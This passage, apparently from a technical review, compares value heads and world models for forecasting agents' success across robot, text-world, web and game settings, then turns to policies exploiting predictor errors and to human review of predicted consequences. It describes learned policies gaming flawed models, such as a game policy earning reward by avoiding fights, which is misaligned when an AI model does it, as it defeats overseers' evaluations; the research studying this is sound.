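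Researchers can also predict the effect of an unfamiliar scene more directly. According to the Gemini Robotics Team, earlier work by Majumdar and colleagues (2025) estimated a policy's performance from the edited first frame alone, by measuring how unusual the image was. That method does not generate video of what happens next, so it could not have shown the robot reaching for the banana. The Veo study reports no comparison of the two methods' accuracy on the same scenes.

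Tu and colleagues' 540 sessions could be used to compare the two methods fairly. A value head would receive the first frame, the instruction and the name of the policy, and predict the chance of success. The video model would receive the same information, and the policy would choose its movements in response to the generated video instead of replaying those from the real session. Researchers would then score both predictions against what the robot did in each session, treating successes and failures separately because an overall average could conceal a bias towards predicting success.

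## Language agents: value heads and predicted next observations

Researchers have compared value heads with simulation in language models, first in mathematics, where a program can simulate exactly, and then in text worlds, where a model has to predict how the environment will respond.

### Sampling the rest of a solution

When a language model works on a maths problem, the state is the problem plus the text written so far. Each action appends more text, so the next state is known exactly, as in Go. The model can complete a partial solution itself, whereas AlphaGo used a weaker policy for its playouts. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the share of correct completions is an unbiased estimate of the model's chance of success from that point.

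*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) compared this estimate with a value head trained alongside the policy using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The head learned from finished returns, so bootstrapping can't explain its errors. The paper's own method replaces the head with sampling. It divides each solution into reasoning steps, has the model write nine completions from each step, and averages the results.

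To measure both, the researchers treated the average of 256 completions as the true value. When the true chance is 0.5, this average has a standard error of about 0.03, compared with 0.17 for nine completions. The main analysis used DeepSeekMath 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on competition problems.

The value head's estimates came within 0.05 of the true value at most 65% of the time, even late in training, while the nine-sample estimates did so 70 to 90% of the time. Nine completions can only give multiples of one ninth, so when the true chance is 0.5, the nearest possible estimates, 0.44 and 0.56, both miss by more than 0.05. The nine-sample estimates' high accuracy therefore probably comes largely from steps after which the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

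The head did worse at comparing steps. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether each method rated the best one highest. For most of training, the head did little better than picking at random. Sampling identified the best step far more often.

The value head's estimates became less accurate towards the end of a solution, while the sampling estimates became more accurate because less of the solution remained undecided. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the value head had memorised the openings of solutions, which resemble the training data, and generalised poorly to the more varied later steps. Similarly, AlphaGo's first value head had memorised whole games.

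### Why the usual check missed the problem

Developers often judge a value head by its explained variance, the share of the variation in true values that its estimates account for. In these experiments it was 0.7 to 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained head.

A head can score well on this measure without being able to compare steps. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of solving half the problems and a 10% chance of solving the rest, and each step raises or lowers the chance by 5 percentage points. A head that outputs 0.9 for every step of an easy problem and 0.1 for every step of a hard one explains about 98% of the variance, but it can't identify the best next step because it gives all of them the same value. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in real solutions also hardly change the chance of success.

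Sampling can locate a mistake in a solution. In one problem, f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and the task is to find g(4). The model mistakenly began by calculating f(4) instead of solving f(x) = 4, and the estimated chance of success fell by 0.6 at that step. In another solution, the estimate fell by 0.3 and then rose by 0.4, although neither step contained a real error or insight. With only nine completions, changes of that size can occur by chance.

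The simulator is exact only for the text. The researchers scored the completions by comparing each final answer with a known correct one. An auditor without the correct answer can read the completions but can't calculate the success rate, whereas a value head gives an estimate for any problem.

These experiments used 2024 models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, so they are dated and don't settle how well value heads work in general. Gao and colleagues report that other work in 2025 also found value estimates for language models to be noisy and biased at first. Their own results, from November 2026, are more favourable to value heads. They show that a head can be close to chance on most comparisons but reliable on a few identifiable ones.

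### Ordering actions in a simulated household

Gao and colleagues use ALFWorld, a simulated household. The agent has up to 40 actions to finish a chore, such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet, and receives a reward only if it succeeds. The policy, the value head and the world model are separately trained versions of one language model with 4 billion parameters.

They first tested whether the value head ranked the better of two actions higher. They carried out each action in a copy of the game and had the head score the real result. To estimate the chance of success after each action, they let the policy play on from that point three times. The head's ranking matched the measured one in 57% of the 195 pairs where the two actions' success rates differed.

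The value head was more accurate when the gap between its two values was larger. It was right 53% of the time in the half of the pairs with the smallest gaps, and 71% of the time in the quarter with the largest. In 12 pairs, one action led to success all three times and the other never did, and the head gave the successful action the higher value in 11 of them.

The 57% probably understates the head's accuracy, because three attempts are a noisy measure. If one action succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, the better one comes out ahead in only about 63% of the cases where their results over three attempts differ. Even a perfect value head would then appear wrong in more than a third of those cases.

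### Choosing by the predicted next observation

The second test added the world model. At every step, the policy proposed four actions, and the agent used one of the rules in the table to choose among them. The policy stayed the same throughout.

| How the agent chose its action | Games won |
|---|---|
| First proposal, with no comparison | 54.4% |
| Majority vote among the four | 56.9% |
| An action that finishes the task at once, otherwise majority vote | 59.5% |
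| Value of the next observation, predicted by an untrained language model | 61.7% |
| Value of the next observation, predicted by the trained world model | 66.4% |
| Value of the true next observation | 70.4% |

Choosing actions by their predicted next observations raised the win rate by 9.5 percentage points over majority vote, about 70% of the gain from using the true observations. Most of that gain can't come from spotting an action that finishes the task, since a rule that did only this won 59.5% of games.

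The remaining gap comes from the list of available actions, which the value head receives along with the observation. This list is updated after a real step, but the world model doesn't predict it, so the head has to use the old one. When the researchers paired the true observation with the old list, the agent won 65.3% of games, about the same as with the predicted observation.

The benefit was smaller for better policies. A policy trained for longer won 89.8% of games without help, 92.5% with predicted observations and 94.0% with true ones.

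### Which part of the forecast is a guess

The researchers also compared the predicted text with what the game displayed in 1,500 transitions. In 71% of them, the true observation followed from what the agent had already seen, such as the message after it puts down a plate. The world model predicted 99.7% of these word for word. Another 20% revealed objects the agent hadn't seen before, such as the contents of a drawer, and the model predicted only 26% of these exactly. In the rest, the game displayed a message that nothing happens.

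Overall accuracy was therefore between 76% and 85%, which describes neither kind of prediction well. Looking at each step separately is much more informative. Suppose an agent plans to open a cupboard, take out a mug and heat it in the microwave. An auditor can rely on the predicted result of heating the mug, provided the agent has it, but the prediction that the cupboard contains a mug is a guess. The auditor can usually tell this in advance, because the agent hasn't opened the cupboard before. A single value for the whole plan wouldn't separate the reliable prediction from the guess.

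The guesses still contain useful information. Given one place that holds the target object and one that doesn't, the world model assigned the higher probability to the correct one 81% of the time, compared with 62% for the untrained model. When the researchers deleted newly revealed objects from the true observations, the agent won only 59.1% of games.

The world model outputs only its single most likely text, so an uncertain prediction looks the same as a near-certain one. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a cupboard contains a mug, and the agent's chance of success is 0.9 if it does and 0.5 if it doesn't. The correct value of opening the cupboard is 0.66. But the model predicts a cupboard without a mug, so even a perfect value head outputs 0.5. Averaging the value head's outputs over several sampled predictions would reduce this error.

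This hybrid method predicts one step and relies on the value head for up to 39 further actions, so confirming the predicted observation checks only a small part of the forecast.

### Calibrating the gaps between values

The gap between the value head's estimates for two actions is hard to interpret on its own. Among pairs of actions whose true chances of success differed by at least 0.4, the estimates differed by only 0.02 to 0.10 on average, so a gap of 0.05 can indicate a very large true difference. Gao and colleagues compare gaps of different sizes with real outcomes during training to work out how far to trust them.

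In each round of training, the agent plays 64 tasks. For each task, the researchers return to three randomly chosen steps of the episode, have the policy try a different action, and play on to the end. Each branch gives real results for two actions from the same state. Before these results enter training, the world model and value head estimate which action is better. The researchers then sort the pairs into three groups by the size of the estimated gap. They set the boundaries so that half of that round's gaps between the best and second-best actions fall in the lowest group and a fifth in the highest.

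A pair counts as +1 if the preferred action succeeded and the other failed, −1 if the reverse happened, and 0 if both had the same result. The average over a group is its gain, *g*. The group's weight, which controls how much its comparisons influence the training of the policy and the value head, is

$$w=\frac{n}{n+40}\cdot\frac{g}{0.05}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where *n* is the number of pairs from the previous four rounds. The first factor reduces the weight when there are few pairs, and a group with fewer than 20 gets no weight at all.

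For example, suppose the group with the largest gaps has 160 pairs. The results differ in 48 of them, and the preferred action is better in 40 and worse in 8. The gain is 32/160, or 0.20, and the formula gives 3.2, so the weight is 1. Suppose the group with the smallest gaps also has 160 pairs. The results differ in 16 of them, and the preferred action is better in 9 and worse in 7. The gain is 2/160, or 0.0125, and the weight is 0.2.

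The calibration helped in ScienceWorld, a harder text world of school science tasks, where the calibrated version won 54.9% of the evaluation games. A version that gave every comparison full weight won 44.0%, and one that used only the largest gaps won 48.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

An auditor could use the same records to estimate how often a preference with a given gap is right, but the estimate would apply only to that environment and that stage of training. In the final rounds in ScienceWorld, preferences with the largest gaps were right in 84% of the pairs whose results differed. In ALFWorld the figure was between 60% and 66%, depending on the stage.

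The records also go out of date. In one run, the researchers stopped updating the world model while the policy kept learning. The share of observations it predicted exactly fell from 81% to 68%. Late in training, its largest-gap preferences were right only 53 to 64% of the time. A comparable run with updates reached 88 to 93%.

The method also requires going back to an earlier state and trying a different action. This was possible in the games because they are deterministic, so replaying the same actions restores the same state. An agent that has sent an email or paid for an order can't go back like this.

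### What the reliable comparisons depend on

Many ScienceWorld tasks end with the agent "focusing" on an object to give its answer. Focusing on the wrong object usually ends the game with a failure message. If the world model predicts a failure or success message, the method ignores the value head and sets the value to 0 for failure or 1 for success.

Late in training, the world model predicted an ending for one of the two actions in 378 of the pairs whose results differed, and 95% of those comparisons were correct. In the other 489 pairs, both actions led to further play, so the comparison depended on the value head's estimates, and only 62% were correct. Forecasts were therefore most reliable when the predicted text already contained the outcome. These forecasts are also the easiest to audit, because anyone can compare the predicted text with the game's actual output.

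Gao and colleagues also tested a value head that skips the predicted observation and estimates the chance of success directly from the present state and a proposed action. It learned from the final results of the actions the agent had taken. Its training otherwise matched that of a version of their method that used the comparisons only to train the policy. Among the pairs with the largest gaps, the direct head was right 76% of the time, compared with 85% for the version with a world model. Across all pairs in which neither action was a focus command, the direct head was right 58% of the time and the version with a world model 55%, a difference too small to favour either. These figures come from each method's own games, but the world model also helped at large gaps when both methods were tested on the same 775 pairs.

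This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' proof, which concerned ideal predictors. Here the world model had more to learn from, because every action produces an observation, even in a failed game, while the direct head learns only from how each game ended. The world model's advantage appeared mainly where the next observation reveals the action's consequence.

### Accuracy over ten or twenty steps

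Gao and colleagues predict a single step, but *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures longer rollouts. It has models predict the same observation from 1 to 10 steps beforehand, so the more distant predictions don't have harder targets. It tests them on ScienceWorld and on CEO-Bench, a simulated business where they forecast cash, subscribers and open problems.

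The table compares four approaches on a scale where 100 is perfect. The first feeds each predicted observation back into the model. In the second, the model receives the whole list of planned actions and predicts only the final observation. In the third, the model lists what each action changes, and ordinary code applies those changes to a written description of the current state. The last repeats the latest known figures.

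| Approach | ScienceWorld, 1 step | ScienceWorld, 10 steps | CEO-Bench, 1 step | CEO-Bench, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 94.5 | 73.7 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Final observation only | 97.0 | 79.6 | 89.0 | 74.8 |
| List of changes | 96.4 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 81.7 |
| Latest figures repeated | – | – | 90.1 | 59.2 |

Compounding error explains only part of the decline, because distant outcomes are harder to predict even without it. In ScienceWorld, the step-by-step model lost about 21 points between 1 and 10 steps, while the model that never used its own predictions as input lost about 17. One-step tests can also mislead. In the last row, repeating old figures scored 90.1 in CEO-Bench, only 2.4 points below the step-by-step model.

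The list of changes was the most accurate approach at ten steps, and people can read it. In Jericho, a collection of text adventure games, it was more accurate than the step-by-step model only when predicting further ahead. After one step, the step-by-step model's error in predicting the game's score was 0.2 points, compared with 1.3 for the list of changes. After twenty steps, its error was 4.7 points, compared with 2.2 for the list.

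Wang and colleagues then added a false statement to the description of the business, that it was losing $5,000 a week. In a model that fed its predicted descriptions back step by step, this lowered the score by 8 to 14 points at every distance from 1 to 10 steps, but the drop didn't keep growing. The score of the model that listed changes fell by only 1.7 points on average. A false detail unrelated to the forecast figures made almost no difference to either model.

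### Forecasts that ignore the plan

A fairly accurate forecast can still be a poor guide to which plan is better, as with Amad and van der Schaar's simulators. To test this, Wang and colleagues continued the same business history under three plans: rapid growth, cost cutting and a control. They gave each model the actions from one plan and checked whether its prediction was closer to that plan's outcome than to the other two. They then subtracted the result of a baseline forecasting model that wasn't given the plan.

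The first two approaches in the table scored below this baseline, at about −0.04, although their average accuracy in CEO-Bench was above 80. The list of changes scored slightly above it, at +0.02, but only after the full training procedure. Accuracy on recorded histories doesn't test whether a forecast changes in the right way when the planned actions change, so an auditor should test this directly by changing the actions.

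### Acting inside a language model's world

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) let agents play entire games inside a world model and then repeated the same actions in the real environment. Their main model predicted 99.9% of single steps exactly in ALFWorld and 98.6% in ScienceWorld. These figures look much better than those of Gao and colleagues, but Li and colleagues gave the model a full description of the starting state in both worlds, so the contents of a closed drawer, for example, were already in its input.

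The success rate of the repeated actions, divided by the agent's normal success rate in the real environment, averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in ScienceWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld (a set of text games) across seven agents. The average fell to 0.67 in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to invent search results.

The ratio compares success rates, so it doesn't measure how many individual steps were right. It also penalises the agent for being unable to react, because the repeated actions stay the same whatever happens.

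A correct average can hide failures, as it did with the robots. In TextWorld, one of the weaker agents, GPT-4o-mini, won every game inside the world model and 97% of games in the real environment, so the predicted success rate was almost right. But only 69% of its simulated games succeeded when repeated in the real environment.

Weaker agents generally had lower ratios, probably because the world model was trained on games played by a stronger agent, GPT-4o, and those games contained few of the mistakes that weaker agents make. In a smaller ScienceWorld test, replacing this training data with games from four different agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81, even though GPT-4o-mini wasn't one of the four.

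Accuracy seems to decline gradually over longer rollouts. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports automatic checks of the states predicted by two kinds of language model. An ordinary model, which writes from left to right, passed 96.1% of checks in the first five steps and 89.4% after step 25. A diffusion model, which fills in text in any order, went from 96.8% to 91.7%. In both models, the share of failed checks rose to more than 2.5 times its early level.

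### Rollouts on the web

Web pages contain much more that a model can't infer from what it has already seen. In WebShop, Li and colleagues found that the errors came mainly from invented search results. When they started the rollouts with real results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to almost 1. A developer can therefore run harmless searches for real and simulate only actions that cost money or are hard to undo. In another test, agents simulated the final purchase before making it and continued shopping if the model predicted failure. With up to four such checks, all seven agents' success rates rose by about 2 to 9 percentage points.

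Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, trained a world model on more than a million recorded interactions with real websites and say it supports simulations of over 30 steps. In their comparison with earlier models, this refers to how much history the model can take into account, not the accuracy of its thirtieth predicted page. They use a language model as the judge in two tests. In the first, the judge decides whether a predicted page shows the correct effect of an action. In the second, it tries to tell the predicted page from a real one, which doesn't test whether the prediction is right.

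In *DynaWeb*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) train web agents on rollouts in which a language model predicts every page after the first. A model also judges from the predicted pages whether the agent completed its task, so the outcome is predicted too. An auditor can read the pages but would have to repeat the agent's clicks on the real site to check a reported success.

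## When a policy is optimised against the predictor

DynaWeb trains its agents in an environment simulated by a language model, so it may reward actions that score well only because the model's predictions are wrong. Optimising a policy against a value head carries the same risk, though the value head's errors have different causes.

### The highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose an agent has two actions, each truly worth 10, and its value head independently rates each one 9 or 11 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two averages 10.5, because it is 11 unless both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time. An agent that picks the action with the higher estimate still gets 10, so the estimate for its chosen action is 0.5 too high on average.

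Q-learning uses the higher estimate in its training targets, so the targets include the extra 0.5. If every state offered two such actions, each target would include the next state's excess plus another 0.5, both discounted by γ. With γ = 0.99, the excess would settle at 49.5, since 0.99 × (49.5 + 0.5) = 49.5.

The bias usually grows with the number of actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) consider *m* equally good actions whose value estimates have errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. The highest estimate is then too high by (*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1) on average, which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten. Errors produce this bias whatever their cause, such as random rewards or a network that fits its data poorly.

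Overestimates can change an agent's choices because they vary between states and actions. Overestimating every action by the same amount would leave those choices unchanged. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested DQN, a network that learns Atari games by Q-learning, and compared its estimates with the discounted returns it went on to earn. The estimates were consistently too high, sometimes vastly. In the two most extreme examples, the agent's scores dropped when the overestimation began.

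Double Q-learning reduces the bias by using one value head to pick the action and another to rate it. In the two-action example, a second head with independent errors would rate the chosen action at 10 on average. The 2015 version for deep networks used a slightly outdated copy of the same network as the second head, so the two share many errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, report that overestimation persists in that version. They trained two heads on different samples of the agent's experience, which reduced the overestimation further and gave better results in 47 of 57 Atari games.

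### Values that experience never corrects

An agent that acts in the real environment corrects some of its overestimates, because it tries the overrated action and gets a worse result than it predicted. It can't correct overestimates this way for states it never reaches.

*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in Dyna, a family of methods in which a value head learns from both real and simulated transitions. An imperfect world model may simulate a state that cannot occur. Real experience never updates that state's value, so the value depends on the network's initial weights and how the network generalises. Bootstrapping then copies this arbitrary value into the estimates for real states. The paper's "hallucinated value hypothesis" is that moving the values of real states towards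 those of simulated states makes it harder to learn a good policy.

In a grid test called BorderWorld, the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal in the centre and could not enter the squares along the border. The world model was perfect except that it let the agent step into the border, and every value estimate started at 1. Three versions of Dyna updated the values of real states towards those of simulated states. They learned high values for squares beside the border, and their agents kept trying to enter it instead of going to the goal. Two other versions avoided this by using a model that predicts which state came *before* a real one, so their update targets always came from real states.

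The researchers planted the flaw in BorderWorld on purpose, but they also tried three standard tasks with learned models and random starting values. When the models stayed fixed, one of the two robust versions generally did best, while in two of the tasks the three vulnerable versions did worse than learning without a model. Continuing to train the models on new experience didn't reliably solve the problem. A value that is too high draws the agent to the place where the model is wrong, where it can collect correcting data, but a value that is too low keeps it away.

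A related problem remains even when the world model is perfect. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examines methods that learn from a fixed log and extend it with rollouts of one to five steps. Some states are so far from the log that a rollout can reach them only at its last step. Training uses the value head's estimates for these states as targets but never corrects them, because no rollout continues from there. The policy learns to head for whichever of these states has the highest estimated value.

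Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else. Scores fell by 84 to 96% on five of nine standard datasets. The methods normally subtract a penalty where the model is uncertain. Their designers intended this to protect against model errors, but it also kept the policy away from states whose value estimates were never corrected. With a perfect model, the penalty disappears. In a small test environment, correcting the values at 0.4% of the states was enough to restore learning.

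### A policy that only the model prefers

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a world model as exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of some pair of policies, giving a higher value to the one that is worse in reality. The courier estimates contain this kind of reversal, since they ranked a policy that delivers 70% of parcels above one that delivers 80%.

By the main theorem, exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, meaning that it contains some policy and every other policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. Such a set contains a reversed pair, two policies that the model ranks in the opposite order to their true values, unless the model ranks all the policies exactly by their true values or all the policies have the same value, either in the model or in reality.

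For example, a courier policy might have two adjustable probabilities, one for taking the ring road and one for phoning ahead. A certain small increase in either adds 1 point to the policy's real value. The model predicts this correctly for the ring road but predicts a gain of only 0.9 points for phoning. If the phoning probability rises by that small amount and the ring-road probability falls by 0.95 of it, the real value rises by 0.05 points, but the model predicts a fall of 0.05. The old and new policies are then a reversed pair, because the model ranks them in the wrong order.

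The same construction works wherever the direction of policy change that improves the predicted outcome differs, even slightly, from the one that improves the real outcome. For a model to have no reversals, the two directions would have to match throughout the region. The proof shows that if they match in one region, they match for all policies, so the model's ranking of policies is identical to the real one. Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem also covers the set of all nearly optimal policies and the set of all nearly deterministic ones.

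A developer who compares only a short list of policies has a guarantee for reward functions that doesn't extend to world models. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for nearly any finite list of policies, some simplified reward function turns certain differences into ties, or ties into differences, without reversing any preference. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample for world models, with two states and three policies, which earn the reward in both states, in one, or in neither. Every possible world model ranks these policies correctly, so none simplifies the ranking. Nothing is exploitable in this example, so it doesn't show that short lists are dangerous. The paper leaves open which lists allow a model that simplifies the ranking safely.

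### How far ahead the model can plan safely

Since tiny reversals may not matter, the paper also considers a relaxed definition. A reversal counts only if reality prefers one policy by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability at any step. Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma then rules out such reversals as long as 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that count, is no greater than

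$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is √400 = 20, so the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.909. Planning with γ = 0.99, a horizon of 100 steps, would require δ to be about 0.0001 for the same tolerance, so the model would have to be roughly a hundred times more accurate to plan nine times as far.

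Longer horizons are not safe in general, as a two-button version of Lobel and Parr's machine shows. One button keeps the machine running and earning 1 per step, and the other has a 1% chance of breaking it permanently at each step. Suppose the model swaps the two buttons. At a horizon of 11, the good button is worth 11 in reality and 10 in the model, while the bad button is worth 10 in reality and 11 in the model. The model's error is exactly 1 for each button, and it grows as the horizon gets longer.

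Within the safe horizon, the proof limits the sum of two gaps, the model's preference for the worse policy and the developer's real loss, to 2ε. The real loss can therefore exceed the tolerance ε. If ε is 1 and the model only slightly prefers the worse policy, the loss can be almost 2.

The theorem shows that reversed pairs exist, but not that training will find one or that the loss will be large. In the two-probability example the loss was 0.05 points. Ariq and Ahmad's models ranked some of their 45 policies in the wrong order but were still useful for choosing between them. Experiments are needed to measure how much damage optimisation does in practice.

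### Training in an imagined game

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) trained a policy entirely inside a world model and evaluated it only in the real environment, a video game. In the game, two teams of five heroes fight over three lanes defended by towers. It has 206 units and lasts up to 6,000 time steps, or ticks. The world model predicts every unit's position, health, stuns and other properties, so a person can read its rollouts at every step. Hand-written rules supply some details, such as when new units appear.

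These imagined games ran for 1,400 ticks, whereas other systems that learn from rollouts typically stop after 15 to 20 steps. The policy controlled one team and played against a program supplied with the game. Real games were used to train the world model and to choose between versions of the policy, but the policy never trained on them directly.

The final policy won 421 of 600 real games (70.2%) from the easier side and none from the harder side. The supplied program also won none from the harder side when it played itself, but it won every game from the easier side, so the policy wasn't the stronger player.

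Early versions did much worse. Agents trained with the game's own rewards and short imagined episodes won no real games. Longer episodes, a reward for winning and more computing power raised the win rate to 5.7%. It reached 33.7% after Kieto adjusted the rewards, mainly by halving the reward for experience points, which heroes gained too easily in the world model.

Further training then made the policy collapse. In two runs it repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. No measurement inside the imagined games tracked the collapse, and the correlation between imagined reward and real wins was only 0.23. In the real games, kills and deaths fell along with wins (correlations above 0.8) because the policy was learning to avoid fights. The training reward penalised deaths and the model still gave too much reward for safe play,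 so avoiding fights scored well in the imagined games.

### Repairing the model where the policy goes

The world model predicted the right number of tower falls on its original data, but on the final policy's games it predicted 1.79 times as many as occurred. After 200 ticks, its predictions of health were worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

Kieto responded with a continuous loop in which the newest policy kept playing real games, and the hundred most recent games supplied a quarter of each batch of the world model's training data. Meanwhile, the policy kept training in the latest version of the model. When the policy moved into unfamiliar situations, the model therefore received examples of them. On games that no version had trained on, the model went from predicting 79% too many tower falls to 16% too many, and its error in heroes' positions after 200 ticks fell from 22.8 to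 9.7 squares.

Kieto measured the effect of this repair by freezing the old and new models and training policies in each from the same starting point. Policies trained in the repaired model won 58.2% of their real games, compared with 49.0% for those trained in the old model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 3.5 to 14.7 percentage points.

The final system also removed the penalty for deaths and added an "anchor", which penalises the policy for straying from the version that has done best in real games. A new version became the anchor only after winning at least nine more games out of 300 on fresh starting conditions. The policy improved without collapsing when training combined the loop, the anchor and the changed reward. The whole project used about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions, so it doesn't show that imagined training saves real experience.

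### Comparing paired timelines

Kieto also built a debugger to find the model's errors. It starts a real game and an imagined one from the same state and gives all ten heroes the same recorded actions in both. After a short warm-up, the world model continues from its own predictions. As in the replay tests of robot video, any difference between the two games then comes from the model. An engineer can step through both games to find the tick where they first differ, then compare any unit's position, health or abilities.

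In one example, after 300 ticks, the imagined hero had just cast a healing spell that the real hero had not, and had failed to cast a stun that the real hero had. Across all the heroes, the model had produced 269 casts, compared with 95 in the real game. Repeating the comparison on many stretches of play gave statistics on such differences. In the table, a predicted event counts as matched if the same event happened to the same hero or tower in the real game within four ticks.

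| Event | Predicted count ÷ real count | Predicted events that matched | The policy's real games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower falls | 1.06 | 33% | Destroyed about 10 towers per game (supplied program: 6) |
| Hero deaths | 0.42 | 47% | Lost 3.3 heroes per kill (supplied program: 0.8) |
| Stuns | 0.17 | 2% | Stunned before 7% of kills (supplied program: 26%) |
| Heals | 0.91 | 3% | Reached 0.13 allies per healing spell (supplied program: 0.83) |

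The model predicted nearly the right number of heals but almost none at the right time, an error that checking only the totals would have missed. The policy's strengths and weaknesses also resembled the model's. The policy was good at taking towers, which the model predicted at about the right rate. It was careless with its heroes' lives, and heroes in the model died less than half as often as they should have.

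Kieto infers that a policy's skills are limited by how well its model represents each part of the game. One could test this directly by improving how the model represents stuns and then checking whether the policy uses them more often. However, the policy played in much the same style before the loop repaired the model, which complicates the idea.

The debugger needs a complete record of the real state. A game can log the health of every unit at every tick, whereas a courier company would have only what its sensors measured.

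### Repairing a model from judgements of realism

Collecting real episodes where a model is wrong can be expensive or dangerous. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people to compare predictions instead. The rater sees two transitions and says which is more physically realistic. Raters must not be asked which is better for the task, because they might then prefer an agent that reaches the exit of a maze sooner by walking through a wall.

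The answers train the world model directly. If the model assigns probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ to the two transitions, it implicitly predicts that the rater will prefer A with probability

$$\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to stepping through the wall and 0.2 to being stopped by it. It predicts a 25% chance that the rater will prefer being stopped. If the rater does prefer that outcome, training shifts probability towards the correct transition.

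A yes-or-no comparison contains little information, so models trained only on such comparisons needed about a million of them to do about as well as, or better than, models trained on 1,000 real transitions. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model and requests comparisons mostly for situations where several copies of it make different predictions. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 comparisons chosen this way raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the situations were chosen at random.

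A program that knew the true rules supplied the answers, so this has so far tested the training method but not human judgement. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured prediction error and uncertainty, so their results don't show whether policies trained in the repaired models do better in reality. Each comparison covered only one step. A person can tell from one step that a wall should stop the agent, but not that heroes in Kieto's game die too rarely.

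### Ensembles and pessimism

Developers can also keep the policy away from the predictor's errors without fixing them. The usual approach is pessimism, or lowering the score of any option whose predicted outcome is uncertain. To measure uncertainty, developers often train an ensemble, which is several copies of a network that start from different random settings, and check how much their outputs differ.

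Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe three methods for training policies in a world model. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward where the models disagree. MOReL ends the rollout when uncertainty passes a threshold. COMBO lowers the value estimates for situations outside the data, without measuring uncertainty explicitly.

A simple method for value heads is to use the lowest estimate in the ensemble. Suppose three heads rate a familiar road at 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85, and an unfamiliar one at 0.95, 0.60 and 0.20. An agent with only the first head would take the unfamiliar road. The lowest estimates are 0.85 and 0.20, so the pessimistic agent takes the familiar one. Sims and colleagues used this method, usually with ten heads, to solve the problem of states at the edge of a rollout. With the true dynamics, it raised the score on one walking-robot dataset from 7.7 to 103.5, where 100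 is about an expert's score.

The same idea works when an agent plans. Spieler and Behnke (2026) note in *Dream-MPC* that TD-MPC2, which plans in a latent world model, overestimates values. Their planner penalises candidate plans where the value heads disagree.

Pessimism can keep an agent from learning whether the unfamiliar road is better. It also fails when every model in the ensemble makes the same mistake. Three versions of KataGo, each with a different defence, all misjudged rings of stones, so an ensemble of them might have given consistent but wrong estimates.

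Collecting new outcomes from the current policy can repair either kind of predictor. RENEW has no obvious equivalent for a value head, because a rater can tell that a van shouldn't pass through a wall but can't tell by looking whether a value of 0.90 should be 0.70.

### Whether an exploited prediction looks wrong

A rollout that exploits an error in the predictor is easy to notice when a step breaks a rule the viewer knows. Anyone watching the imagined agent in BorderWorld would see it enter the wall. With a value head trained on those rollouts, the viewer would see only that squares near the wall have high values, and those values could be legitimate.

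In the experiments of Sims and colleagues, the problem was visible in the estimated values but not in the short rollouts. On the walking-robot data, the rewards in the model averaged 3.96 per step, the same as in reality. With γ = 0.99, such rewards add up to about 400 at most, but the estimated values passed 10 billion. An auditor could catch this with simple arithmetic. But a value head that outputs a probability of success can't exceed 1, so an exploited estimate might be an unremarkable 0.95, which the same check would miss.

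Kieto's policy exploited errors that were hard to see with either rollouts or value estimates. A hero surviving one fight looks normal, so the error is visible only in how often heroes survive. Real games revealed the failure, and they would also have revealed that a value head was predicting too many wins. The readable rollouts became useful after that, because the paired timelines showed which events the model was getting wrong.

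Real tests also become less reliable when developers use them to choose a policy. Of the versions that Kieto trained before the loop, the one that looked best had won 45% of the 60 games used to compare them, but it won 34% of 300 games that weren't used to make any choice. As with the two actions worth 10, the highest of many noisy results is usually too high, even when every result comes from the real game.

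## Human review of predicted consequences: the diamond vault and Guaranteed Safe AI

Kieto's policy scored well because its world model was wrong, and real games exposed the error. But reviewers can also approve a disastrous plan when the predictor is right about everything they will see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with a vault that protects a diamond.

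### A correct video of a stolen diamond

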